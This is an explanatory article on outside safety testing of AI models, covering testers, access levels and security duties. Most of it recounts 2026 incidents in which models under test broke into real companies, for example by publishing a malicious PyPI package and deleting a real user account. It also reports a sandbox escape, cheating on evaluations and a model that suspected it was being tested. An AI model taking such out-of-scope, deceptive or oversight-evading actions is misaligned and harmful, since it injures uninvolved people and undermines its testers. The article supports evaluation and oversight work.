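# Third-party safety testing of AI models: isolation, monitoring and stopping rules

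## Who tests AI models from outside, and how does a test run?

In third-party safety testing, a company, non-profit or public body examines an AI model it did not build. The tester gives the model a defined group of tasks, called an evaluation, and measures what the model can do or how it behaves. The developer, the company that built the model, considers the results when deciding whether to release it and under what restrictions. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, and at that time no law required developers to give any of them access. Outside testing drew little public attention until the summer of 2026, when models under test attacked the systems of real companies and tried to deceive real people. Since then, the safety of the tests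 themselves has been a separate subject of attention.

### Why the test comes before release, and why the safeguards come off

A developer that learns of a dangerous ability before release can make the model decline certain requests, restrict who may use it, or postpone the launch. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that ends in a decision about release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* warns that without such testing, a model able to hack companies or help make biological weapons could reach the public before anyone knew what it could do.

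Safeguards get in the way of such a test. Many released models come with misuse classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests or outputs. If a filtered model refuses a tester's request to break into a practice server, the tester learns that the filter works on that request but not whether the model could have broken in. That ability matters because filters fail. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, and reported success against the best-defended systems.

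A developer that wants to know how much harm a model could do if its filter failed has to test the model without the filter. AISI switches filters off to find the most that a model can do, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the practice standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Government guidance now assumes the practice too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) lists reduced or disabled safeguards among the conditions of higher-risk testing.

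When the filter is disabled for a test, the tester handles a more dangerous version of the model than ordinary customers will get, and the test environment has to contain it without the filter. The scores are also for that unfiltered version. AISI cautions that its own combination of open internet access and disabled filters does not reflect how developers offer these models to the public.

Some evaluators think a test just before release comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a capable misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from its developer's, "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing, before any release, which supports his view. His argument is a reason to add earlier tests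 but not to drop the pre-release test, because strangers can start to misuse the model once it is released.

### Who the testers are, and who pays them

Irregular is a security company whose customers include AI developers. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023, and it operated as Pattern Labs until it launched publicly with $80 million in funding, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led the round, and Irregular said at the time that its annual revenue was in the millions of dollars. The company works from Tel Aviv. It had roughly 45 employees when the New York Times profiled it in a report carried by The Indian Express, and Nevo said it had 50 a little later in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*. It has overseen security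 tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and also works for governments.

Irregular tests models' ability to carry out attacks, including whether they can evade antivirus software or conduct an offensive operation on their own. The company also develops defences against whatever it finds. Like firms that sell penetration tests, the authorised break-ins businesses use to check their own security, Irregular is paid by the party it examines.

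METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded by donations. Beth Barnes started it in 2022, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, it began as ARC Evals, a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. METR studies AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps without a person directing each one. It wants to know whether the agents' developers are on track to lose control of them. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, the abilities it examines include completing long tasks alone, exploiting security flaws, acquiring resources and undermining the evaluation itself. METR's *Why donate?* also lists a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI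 use internally.

Foundations, individual donors and AISI fund this work, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept significant amounts of free tokens from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token. Funding has recently become plentiful. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers. It had 20 employees when TIME visited in 2024 and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026.

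CNBC groups Apollo Research and Transluce with METR in a field of small outside evaluators, mostly non-profits, whose main work has been to assess what models can do and flag bad behaviour. Hobbhahn's remarks show that Apollo is concerned about models that pursue their own aims. Transluce is a research non-profit, and its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. Other evaluators specialise by subject, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology.

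Nobody has settled how such groups should be funded. Anthropic paid directly for staff from the consulting firm Accenture to work as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to that of employees, but said that the funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) records that the company gave a METR team similar access in October 2026. Unlike Accenture, METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses.

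AISI is the publicly funded government body among the testers. The British government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute because, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, governments cannot regulate a technology well unless they understand it. Its remit is wider than Irregular's or METR's. By late 2024 AISI had built tests for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, the strength of safeguards and effects on society. Its more recent work includes attacks on AI companies' internal monitoring systems to see whether they hold up. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and its state backing gives it no right to demand access. It also funds METR and has published joint research with Irregular.

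### One cyber evaluation, from agreement to report

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the best public description of a commercial test, though the test it describes went wrong. The test evaluated whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized firm reach sensitive data in the firm's production database, the live database the business runs on. This section describes how the test ordinarily works, using figures from AISI where Irregular gives none. A later section covers the incident.

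A test begins with its scope, meaning the systems and actions that the people running it authorise. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists what the parties to an ordinary penetration test write down: the targets, the systems that are off limits, the credentials the tester may use, the conditions that require a stop, a duty to give notice if the tester comes across production data, and rules for keeping and destroying evidence. The malicious-employee test covered a threat that Irregular's partners and its own analysts had each identified as a risk worth measuring. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup and assumptions with the customer, which suggests that the earlier paperwork left room for misunderstanding.

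The developer then gives the tester access to the model, often through a connection to the developer's servers. Axios found that researchers often have to share a single connection, with a cap on usage, with other testers. Irregular runs at least two models side by side, the one the developer intends to release and a baseline. If the new model completes an attack that the baseline could not, the developer learns what the release would add to an attacker's abilities, which is hard to tell from the new model's score alone.

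Testers then set up a scenario. The simplest kind of cyber test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These exercises measure one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many steps across several machines, so testers also build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for attack and defence exercises. The range in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In Irregular's scenario, which is also of this larger kind, the agent had to survey the company's assets, find and use private keys (secret codes that grant access), gather information about its surroundings, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

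The test runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where the agent's commands take effect. AISI builds its sandboxes from virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, to keep the agents away from the institute's other systems. A sandbox can still have internet access. Irregular says that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test because real attackers use the internet too.

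An engineer also writes the prompt, the instructions that the agent receives at the start. In the malicious-employee test, the prompt included the fictional company's name and the internal addresses where the agent would find it. According to The Indian Express, Irregular typically also tells the model in its prompts that it is in a safe testing environment and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal. This instruction is sensible in a sealed simulation, but without isolation it permits the agent to attack any system it can reach.

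Then the tester launches the runs. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from first instruction to end, and Irregular's process typically involves thousands of runs or more across the models being compared. Lahav told Globes that dozens or even hundreds of instances of a single model may run at once. The settings vary between experiments to cover a broad range of threats. A single run can last hundreds of turns, in which the agent issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next.

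Tests use many runs because a model that succeeds at a task once may fail on the next attempt. Testers therefore need to estimate its success rate, and a few attempts give a poor estimate. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed AISI's 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts. By a standard calculation, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. With 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval would shrink to between 27% and 33%. More runs also make rare behavior easier to detect. An event that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a one in four chance of appearing in 3,000 runs, and practically no chance of appearing in ten.

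The simplest way to score a model is by the share of tasks it solves. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. On a range, testers can also count the steps a model completes, which gives credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Irregular sometimes sets an impossible task and scores the techniques the model tries.

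These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. AISI gave each attempt on the range a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so its result is a lower bound on its ability. The model never finished another range, built around industrial control equipment. It got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment. The ranges also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended company.

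Testers use transcripts to check how a model got its score. A transcript records the model's messages, visible reasoning and tool use during a run. Among other things, it shows whether the model solved the tasks without cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reading every transcript would take too long. At ten minutes each, 3,000 transcripts would take 500 hours, and ten minutes is a short time to read several hundred turns. Testers therefore combine automated scanning with expert reading of selected runs.

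When the test ends, the tester reports to the developer. Irregular, for example, tells the developer how capable the model is as an attacker and recommends safeguards. The developer may then change the model or its filters and test again. Developers usually mention outside results in the system card, the public document that accompanies a new model, but NPR notes that it can give few details of how the tester reached them. AISI and METR also publish their own reports.

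Even the people who produce the findings disagree about how much they are worth. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from the results about situations outside the test. This is harder still when models recognise a test and behave better during it. Stosz still counts evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Both views can be right, because there is little other evidence before release.

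### How long the testers get

Irregular usually completes such an evaluation in 48 to 72 hours, including thousands of runs, the scoring and any transcript checking the tester manages to do. The company does not build every scenario from scratch in that time, and some of its tests take weeks, but this is roughly the pace just before a launch.

Other testers report similar pressure. SecureBio had already cut back the scope of its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, when it received four business days for the work instead of the agreed five. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. These figures can't be combined into an industry average because they cover a turnaround, a working period and a notice period. All are shorter than the minimum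 of 20 business days that an independent evaluation often needs according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several testing organisations have adopted.

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Lahav blamed the incidents at his company on human error and time pressure. A team with three days for thousands of runs has little time to check that the environment is built as everyone assumes. The developers set the deadlines, and the testers can't easily refuse them because they need the developers' goodwill to get any access.

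### Three failures that look alike

Journalists covering the 2026 incidents often write that models "broke out". Globes used the phrase in a heading above the Irregular cases, although in the same article Lahav attributed them to a configuration error. The phrase covers three different failures, each of which needs a different fix.

An open path is an internet connection left available by mistake in a test that was supposed to run in isolation. The model can use it without defeating any controls. This is what happened at Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Lahav later said that the isolation controls had not been set up as intended and that the models had not subverted them. His account is easier to believe because he was blaming his own company,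 and Anthropic also attributes the connection to a misconfiguration. An open path explains how a model could reach a real system, but not why it attacked one. Irregular reports that the models kept to the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

An out-of-scope action is an act by an agent that nobody authorised. It can happen through access the tester left open unintentionally or access the tester granted on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the Irregular cases, which were of the first kind, with the one at AISI, which had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations, and one tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI states that no agent escaped its sandbox. The sandbox protected the institute's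 own systems, as intended, but was not designed to keep agents from reaching the rest of the world.

In a sandbox escape, an agent defeats a technical barrier meant to contain it. The July break-in at Hugging Face began with such an escape, during a test that OpenAI ran itself without Irregular's involvement. According to Anthropic's summary of OpenAI's disclosure, the models got out of an isolated environment through a "zero-day", a previously unknown security flaw. The flaw was in software that passes program downloads to machines with no other outside connection. SC Media argues that this case should be kept separate from the Irregular incidents because misconfiguring an environment is a technically different failure from an agent defeating its barriers.

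Lahav told Bloomberg that closing the open path was straightforward and took less than a day. AISI had to reconsider what its agents should be able to reach, because its problem was not a faulty setting. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened network controls and built monitoring for runs in progress. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced the return of most evaluation activity on 1 October, about two months after the discovery. An escape through an unknown flaw is harder to prepare for than either of these problems, since checking the settings before launch would not have found it.

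## What access do outside testers get, and how must they protect it?

Testers learn more about a model if they can read its reasoning, train it further or examine its internal workings, rather than only send it questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers can often only send queries, and that the developer decides whether they get more access. Developers attach conditions to deeper access because it exposes valuable secrets to the tester.

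### What each kind of access reveals

A tester with no early access has to wait for the public release and test the model with its safeguards on. Usage limits can also keep the number of runs too low for reliable statistics (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

A tester with black-box access can send prompts to an unreleased model and read its outputs. The findings are useful for the launch decision only if the tested version resembles the released one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates. An assessor with both can check whether a problem found early remains in the launch candidates.

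The developer may also remove safeguards. It can switch off the misuse classifiers, but the model's training may still make it refuse a request. Or it can supply a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. If a helpful-only model fails at a dangerous task, the tester can be more confident that it lacks the ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that testers in cybersecurity and biology received models with and without mitigations, which lets them measure how much protection the mitigations add.

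Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This helps them detect sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly in a test. Apollo Research led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model answered correctly anyway, so its answers gave little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found signs in the reasoning that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control samples. It may have answered honestly because it thought someone was checking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which describes the case, adds that METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.

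Grey-box access opens part of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a certain short, dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who samples 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but a tester with log-probabilities can calculate the answer's probability without sampling it.

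Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples the tester chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a better estimate of the most a model could do, but it takes computing infrastructure that few testers have. When OpenAI wanted to know whether criminals could fine-tune its openly downloadable gpt-oss models for attacks, it did the training itself and asked outside assessors to review the method. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments.

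White-box access includes a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and its gradients, which show how changes inside the model would alter its output. Testers can use them to search for behaviour that their prompts did not trigger. A backdoor, for instance, is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal, and black-box testers are unlikely to guess the signal. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, reports on a May 2026 event held there. Participants thought evaluators might also need to see raw reasoning and internal representations because models can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

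None of this requires giving testers the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and return activations through an interface, or invite the tester to work on site. Developers have most reason to refuse access to the weights because someone with a copy could run the model without any of the developer's controls.

Testers can learn things from a developer's internal documents that testing alone may not reveal. The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can show whether the model refuses a task because it was instructed to or because it can't do it. Full reports of the developer's own tests can show that the developer tested the model only with safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous. Developers sometimes offer a short assurance instead. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's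 findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This reveals little confidential information, but a tester can't check it without seeing the results.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it. They wrote the scheme partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

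| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, assertions about internal test results, description of safeguards | Minor updates and lower-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, classifier responses | Tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | Significant jumps in capability |
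| AL3 (white-box) | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines, direct access to the classifiers | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

AL1 and AL2 also call for at least 20 business days of testing, and AL3 for more. In January 2026, testing in practice fell well short of that. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, too short for even AL1. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) also described outside assessments as mostly black-box.

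Government testers have sometimes had more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safeguards, along with classifier scores and lists of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues used only public information, so private arrangements may give testers more access than they found.

They believe developers could offer AL2 now, and the case for it is stronger because developers have already offered log-probabilities and fine-tuning. Most of their proposed safeguards come from industries where outside inspectors already handle secrets: limited accounts, supervised document rooms and non-disclosure agreements. For the model itself, they suggest controlled interfaces and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware where a tester can run an analysis without seeing the underlying data. Enclaves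 are further off because they still require every party to be online at once. All of the safeguards take up the time of staff who may have no experience with them.

### RUSI's map of the risks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the fullest study of the risks of such access, came out two months before the incidents of summer 2026. It drew on three online workshops that RUSI held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts, involving 39 people in all. Google supported the project and has an interest in the access rules because outside testers examine its models, although RUSI states that the views are not necessarily Google's. Testers also contributed, including Omer Nevo of Irregular and Conrad Stosz of Transluce.

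The paper centres on an access–risk matrix. The rows are kinds of access, from sending the model simple queries to using the computers that run it. The columns are dangers such as theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental leaks, stolen logins and accounts that stay open after a contract ends. The paper rates each combination "high" if the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" if it makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" if it contributes only indirectly.

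Permission to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards and using the model to cause harm. Permission to query a model ranks among the least dangerous, but it still gets a medium rating for theft, because someone could send the model vast numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access needs some protection.

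The ratings are expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Few of their real-world examples come from testing. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the complete model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is good evidence that weights can leak once they leave the developer, but little evidence of how often professional testers working through an interface lose anything.

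Hurel and colleagues found that developers currently decide on access case by case, that security expectations are inconsistent, and that no shared international standard exists. They recommend adopting a common vocabulary for access levels, setting shared rules for granting, securing and revoking access, and revising the matrix regularly as data on real incidents comes in.

Their paper adopts the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but places the raw chain of thought at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include it in AL1. A contract that promised "AL1 access" would therefore let a tester read the model's reasoning under Charnock and colleagues' definition, but might not under the other paper's.

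### What testers must do to protect what they receive

Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 are the clearest published evidence of testers' duties. The tester must keep confidential information secret, use it only for the agreed work, and enforce procedures that minimise unauthorised use or disclosure. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the tester produces with them. The tester also needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

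OpenAI says that access to helpful-only models and similar material requires "strict security measures", but the excerpts don't name any specific measure. OpenAI also mentions "zero-data retention where needed", but as something it provides to testers, so this doesn't show that testers must delete data. More detailed duties may well exist, but according to the excerpts, the terms of the agreement are confidential, which would keep a tester from publishing them.

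Most of the specific measures are therefore known only as proposals for AI testing, even where other industries use them routinely.

| Duty | What it guards against | Status in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, and approval before publication | Leaks of trade secrets or dangerous findings | Documented in OpenAI's contract excerpts |
| Procedures against unauthorised use | Careless or dishonest staff | Documented there, in general terms only |
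| Screening of staff | An insider who steals or misuses the model | Proposed by Hurel and colleagues and by Charnock and colleagues |
| Temporary accounts with limited rights | Stolen logins, and access that outlasts the test | Proposed by both |
| Logs of what testers do | Misuse that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as mass copying of outputs | Proposed by both |
| Secure rooms, or machines that block exports | Copying of weights or documents | Proposed by both |
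| Destruction of data after the test | Later theft of transcripts and results | Proposed by Hurel and colleagues |

Hurel and colleagues add that a developer should assess a tester's security before granting access, and that testers should have a fixed number of hours to report a dangerous ability they discover. Developers would build the technical controls and share responsibility for most of the procedures and contract terms with testers, leaving no measure to the tester alone. This is sensible because a developer can make an account expire automatically rather than rely on a tester's promise to stop using it.

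### Can security rules keep testers out?

A developer could also use any of these requirements as grounds to refuse a tester access. A small non-profit might fail a security assessment that a company like Irregular would pass, and a developer that dislikes scrutiny could deliberately set requirements that small testers can't meet. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, outlines how its members use secure outside assessments "where appropriate", and in practice the developer decides when that is.

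Hurel's RUSI commentary, *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), puts the objection in a wider context. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic suspended access for every customer in response. As quoted, the order would also cover testers in London or Tel Aviv. Hurel accepts that there are good reasons to vet people and give them different levels of access. But she objects that governments and companies set the conditions out of public view, and that those excluded have no clear way to challenge the decision.

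The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert paper is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". The principle is right, but there is little to enforce it. The paper deliberately leaves "sufficient access" undefined and sets up no body to hear appeals from rejected testers. Similarly, in the contract excerpts, the clause requiring OpenAI's approval for publication doesn't limit its reasons for refusing, though OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after such a review.

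Controlled interfaces answer the objection better. If the weights never leave the developer's servers, a tester can't lose them, so that risk is no reason to withhold a model's chain of thought. A developer may still have a real secret to protect when it refuses to share log-probabilities, because researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from those alone. Hurel's proposal to publish access criteria would let outsiders compare a refusal with the stated rule.

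### Protecting people from the model

The danger so far has been that people might steal, leak or misuse a model. In the summer of 2026, models themselves acted against companies and individuals who had nothing to do with the tests. Measures against theft do little to prevent this, because an agent's commands often run in a different place from where the model's weights are stored. The weights can be secure on the developer's servers while the commands run on the tester's machines, where an agent with an internet connection can reach people and companies outside the test.

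Before that summer, the published work on access was mostly about protecting the model. Hurel and colleagues name three sources of risk (deliberate attack, accident and misbehaviour by the model) and say they concentrate on the human role in the first two. The matrix rates tools and network access, the kind of access involved in the summer's incidents, high for backdoors that let attackers keep their access and medium for hidden instructions in outside content. The entry under "weaponisation", the column for real-world harm, is "N/A". Charnock and colleagues likewise discuss leaks, overworked staff and evaluators who misuse a model, but not a model that attacks someone uninvolved in the test.

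Testers already took some precautions against the problem in their daily work. AISI, for example, ran its agents in sandboxes to protect its own systems. But a tester could have met every duty in the table above and still left an open path to the internet. For example, catching a thief requires reviewing logs of what the tester's staff ask of the model, while catching a runaway agent requires watching what the model does to other computers while the test is still running.

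After the incidents, OpenAI promised in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (4 August 2026) to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover what it expects of testers on isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, the events that require a test to stop. The contract excerpts OpenAI had published nine months earlier mention none of these.

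## How did models tested by Irregular break into real companies?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems during tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic has published far more about its cases than the other developers have about theirs, so most of what outsiders know comes from two of its reports. The first, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out on 30 July. The second, a longer assessment of how the models had behaved, came out in September. It added a fourth incident and revised the first report's main conclusion.

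### How a closed exercise came to be open

All of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew this at the time.

The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. In the malicious-employee test, Irregular did give the target's internal addresses, but that didn't necessarily make it clear that everything else was off limits.

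The models reached the internet in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 worked in a software container, a closed-off compartment on a computer, that had a direct connection. Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access. An unreleased research model routed its traffic through the machines it was supposed to attack, which were online, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found the same route. Hackers in such an exercise routinely use credentials they find and move from one machine to the next, so the models could get online without breaking through a barrier.

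Irregular's engineers normally check that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, but in a separate mistake they missed a little-known real domain. A model that searched online for its fictional target could therefore find a working website under that company's name.

In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model looked for the flag elsewhere only after it had failed to break into the intended target or had lost contact with it. At first it had some reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise, because its instructions ruled out the real internet. Testers also fill practice networks with realistic details, so a target that looked real could still have been part of the exercise.

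Anthropic had switched off the misuse classifiers for these tests. But the models still had their ordinary safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that some testers receive, so they could have refused to go on.

### Anthropic's four incidents

For its July report, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in six runs, and each incident affected a different organisation. These runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

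Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. Its task was to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the name. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of all the business's users, read their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories. It stopped when the business's server no longer responded.

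Opus 4.7 attacked the same business in the other three runs. Across all four, it extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In its July report, Anthropic called this the most serious impact and didn't mention any deletion. The model's reasoning shows that it recognised the system as real in all four runs. In two, it decided the real company must be part of the exercise. The fact that the company was real didn't make it stop in any of the runs.

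Mythos 5 caused the second incident, in a single run. A document in the exercise told employees of a made-up company to install a software package from PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package didn't exist. If Mythos 5 published one under that name, the company's computers would install it and run whatever code it contained. Anthropic isn't sure, but thinks it plausible, that the exercise's designers intended this solution, which would have harmed nobody on a simulated registry.

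Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. To pay for one, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published the malicious package.

Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

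Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and thought the year, 2026, looked fake. When the scanners began to install its package, it treated them as a scripted part of the exercise.

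The research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through the task because the test environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model then used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and mistook the machines near its target for other competitors' practice systems.

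One of these machines belonged to a real company. The research model broke in with well-known techniques, downloaded files and inserted a script that would let it control the machine remotely. About 200 actions later, it recognised the company's name, concluded that the system was real and outside the scope of the test, and stopped.

Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally given its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The model identified the problem and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to stop seven more times.

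Between those attempts, it kept looking for the flag and got into a third party's machine, where it found a password that gave it administrator rights. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance. Its reasoning mentioned that the machines might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its steps, and never addressed whether the attack was authorised.

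After this discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

### What OpenAI, Meta and Google have confirmed

OpenAI described its case in its statement of 4 August. Its models had also been told that they had no internet access. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a model exploited what appeared to be a basic vulnerability in the real website. According to Irregular's investigation, the model also found credentials for operating the site and used them. When OpenAI published the statement, Irregular's audit was still under way and had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

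Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone, who said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, internet access and that the model had then exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Stone promised a full retrospective once Meta had the facts. The Information, citing people familiar with the incident rather than Meta, reported that the model had also altered the victim's internal environment, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*.

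Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, which Google confirmed after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says that one of them had the same name as the fictional target, and that Gemini guessed a password to enter its service. In the other two cases, the model searched the web for the company's name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them.

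TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini believed the three websites were within the scope of the test. Google also says that Gemini stopped in all three cases. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that it stopped once it realised the companies were real. Google says the incidents caused no harm and doesn't regard them as misalignment.

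ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini with Claude, saying that Claude did not stop after realising it was accessing real companies. That is true of Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's research model did stop.

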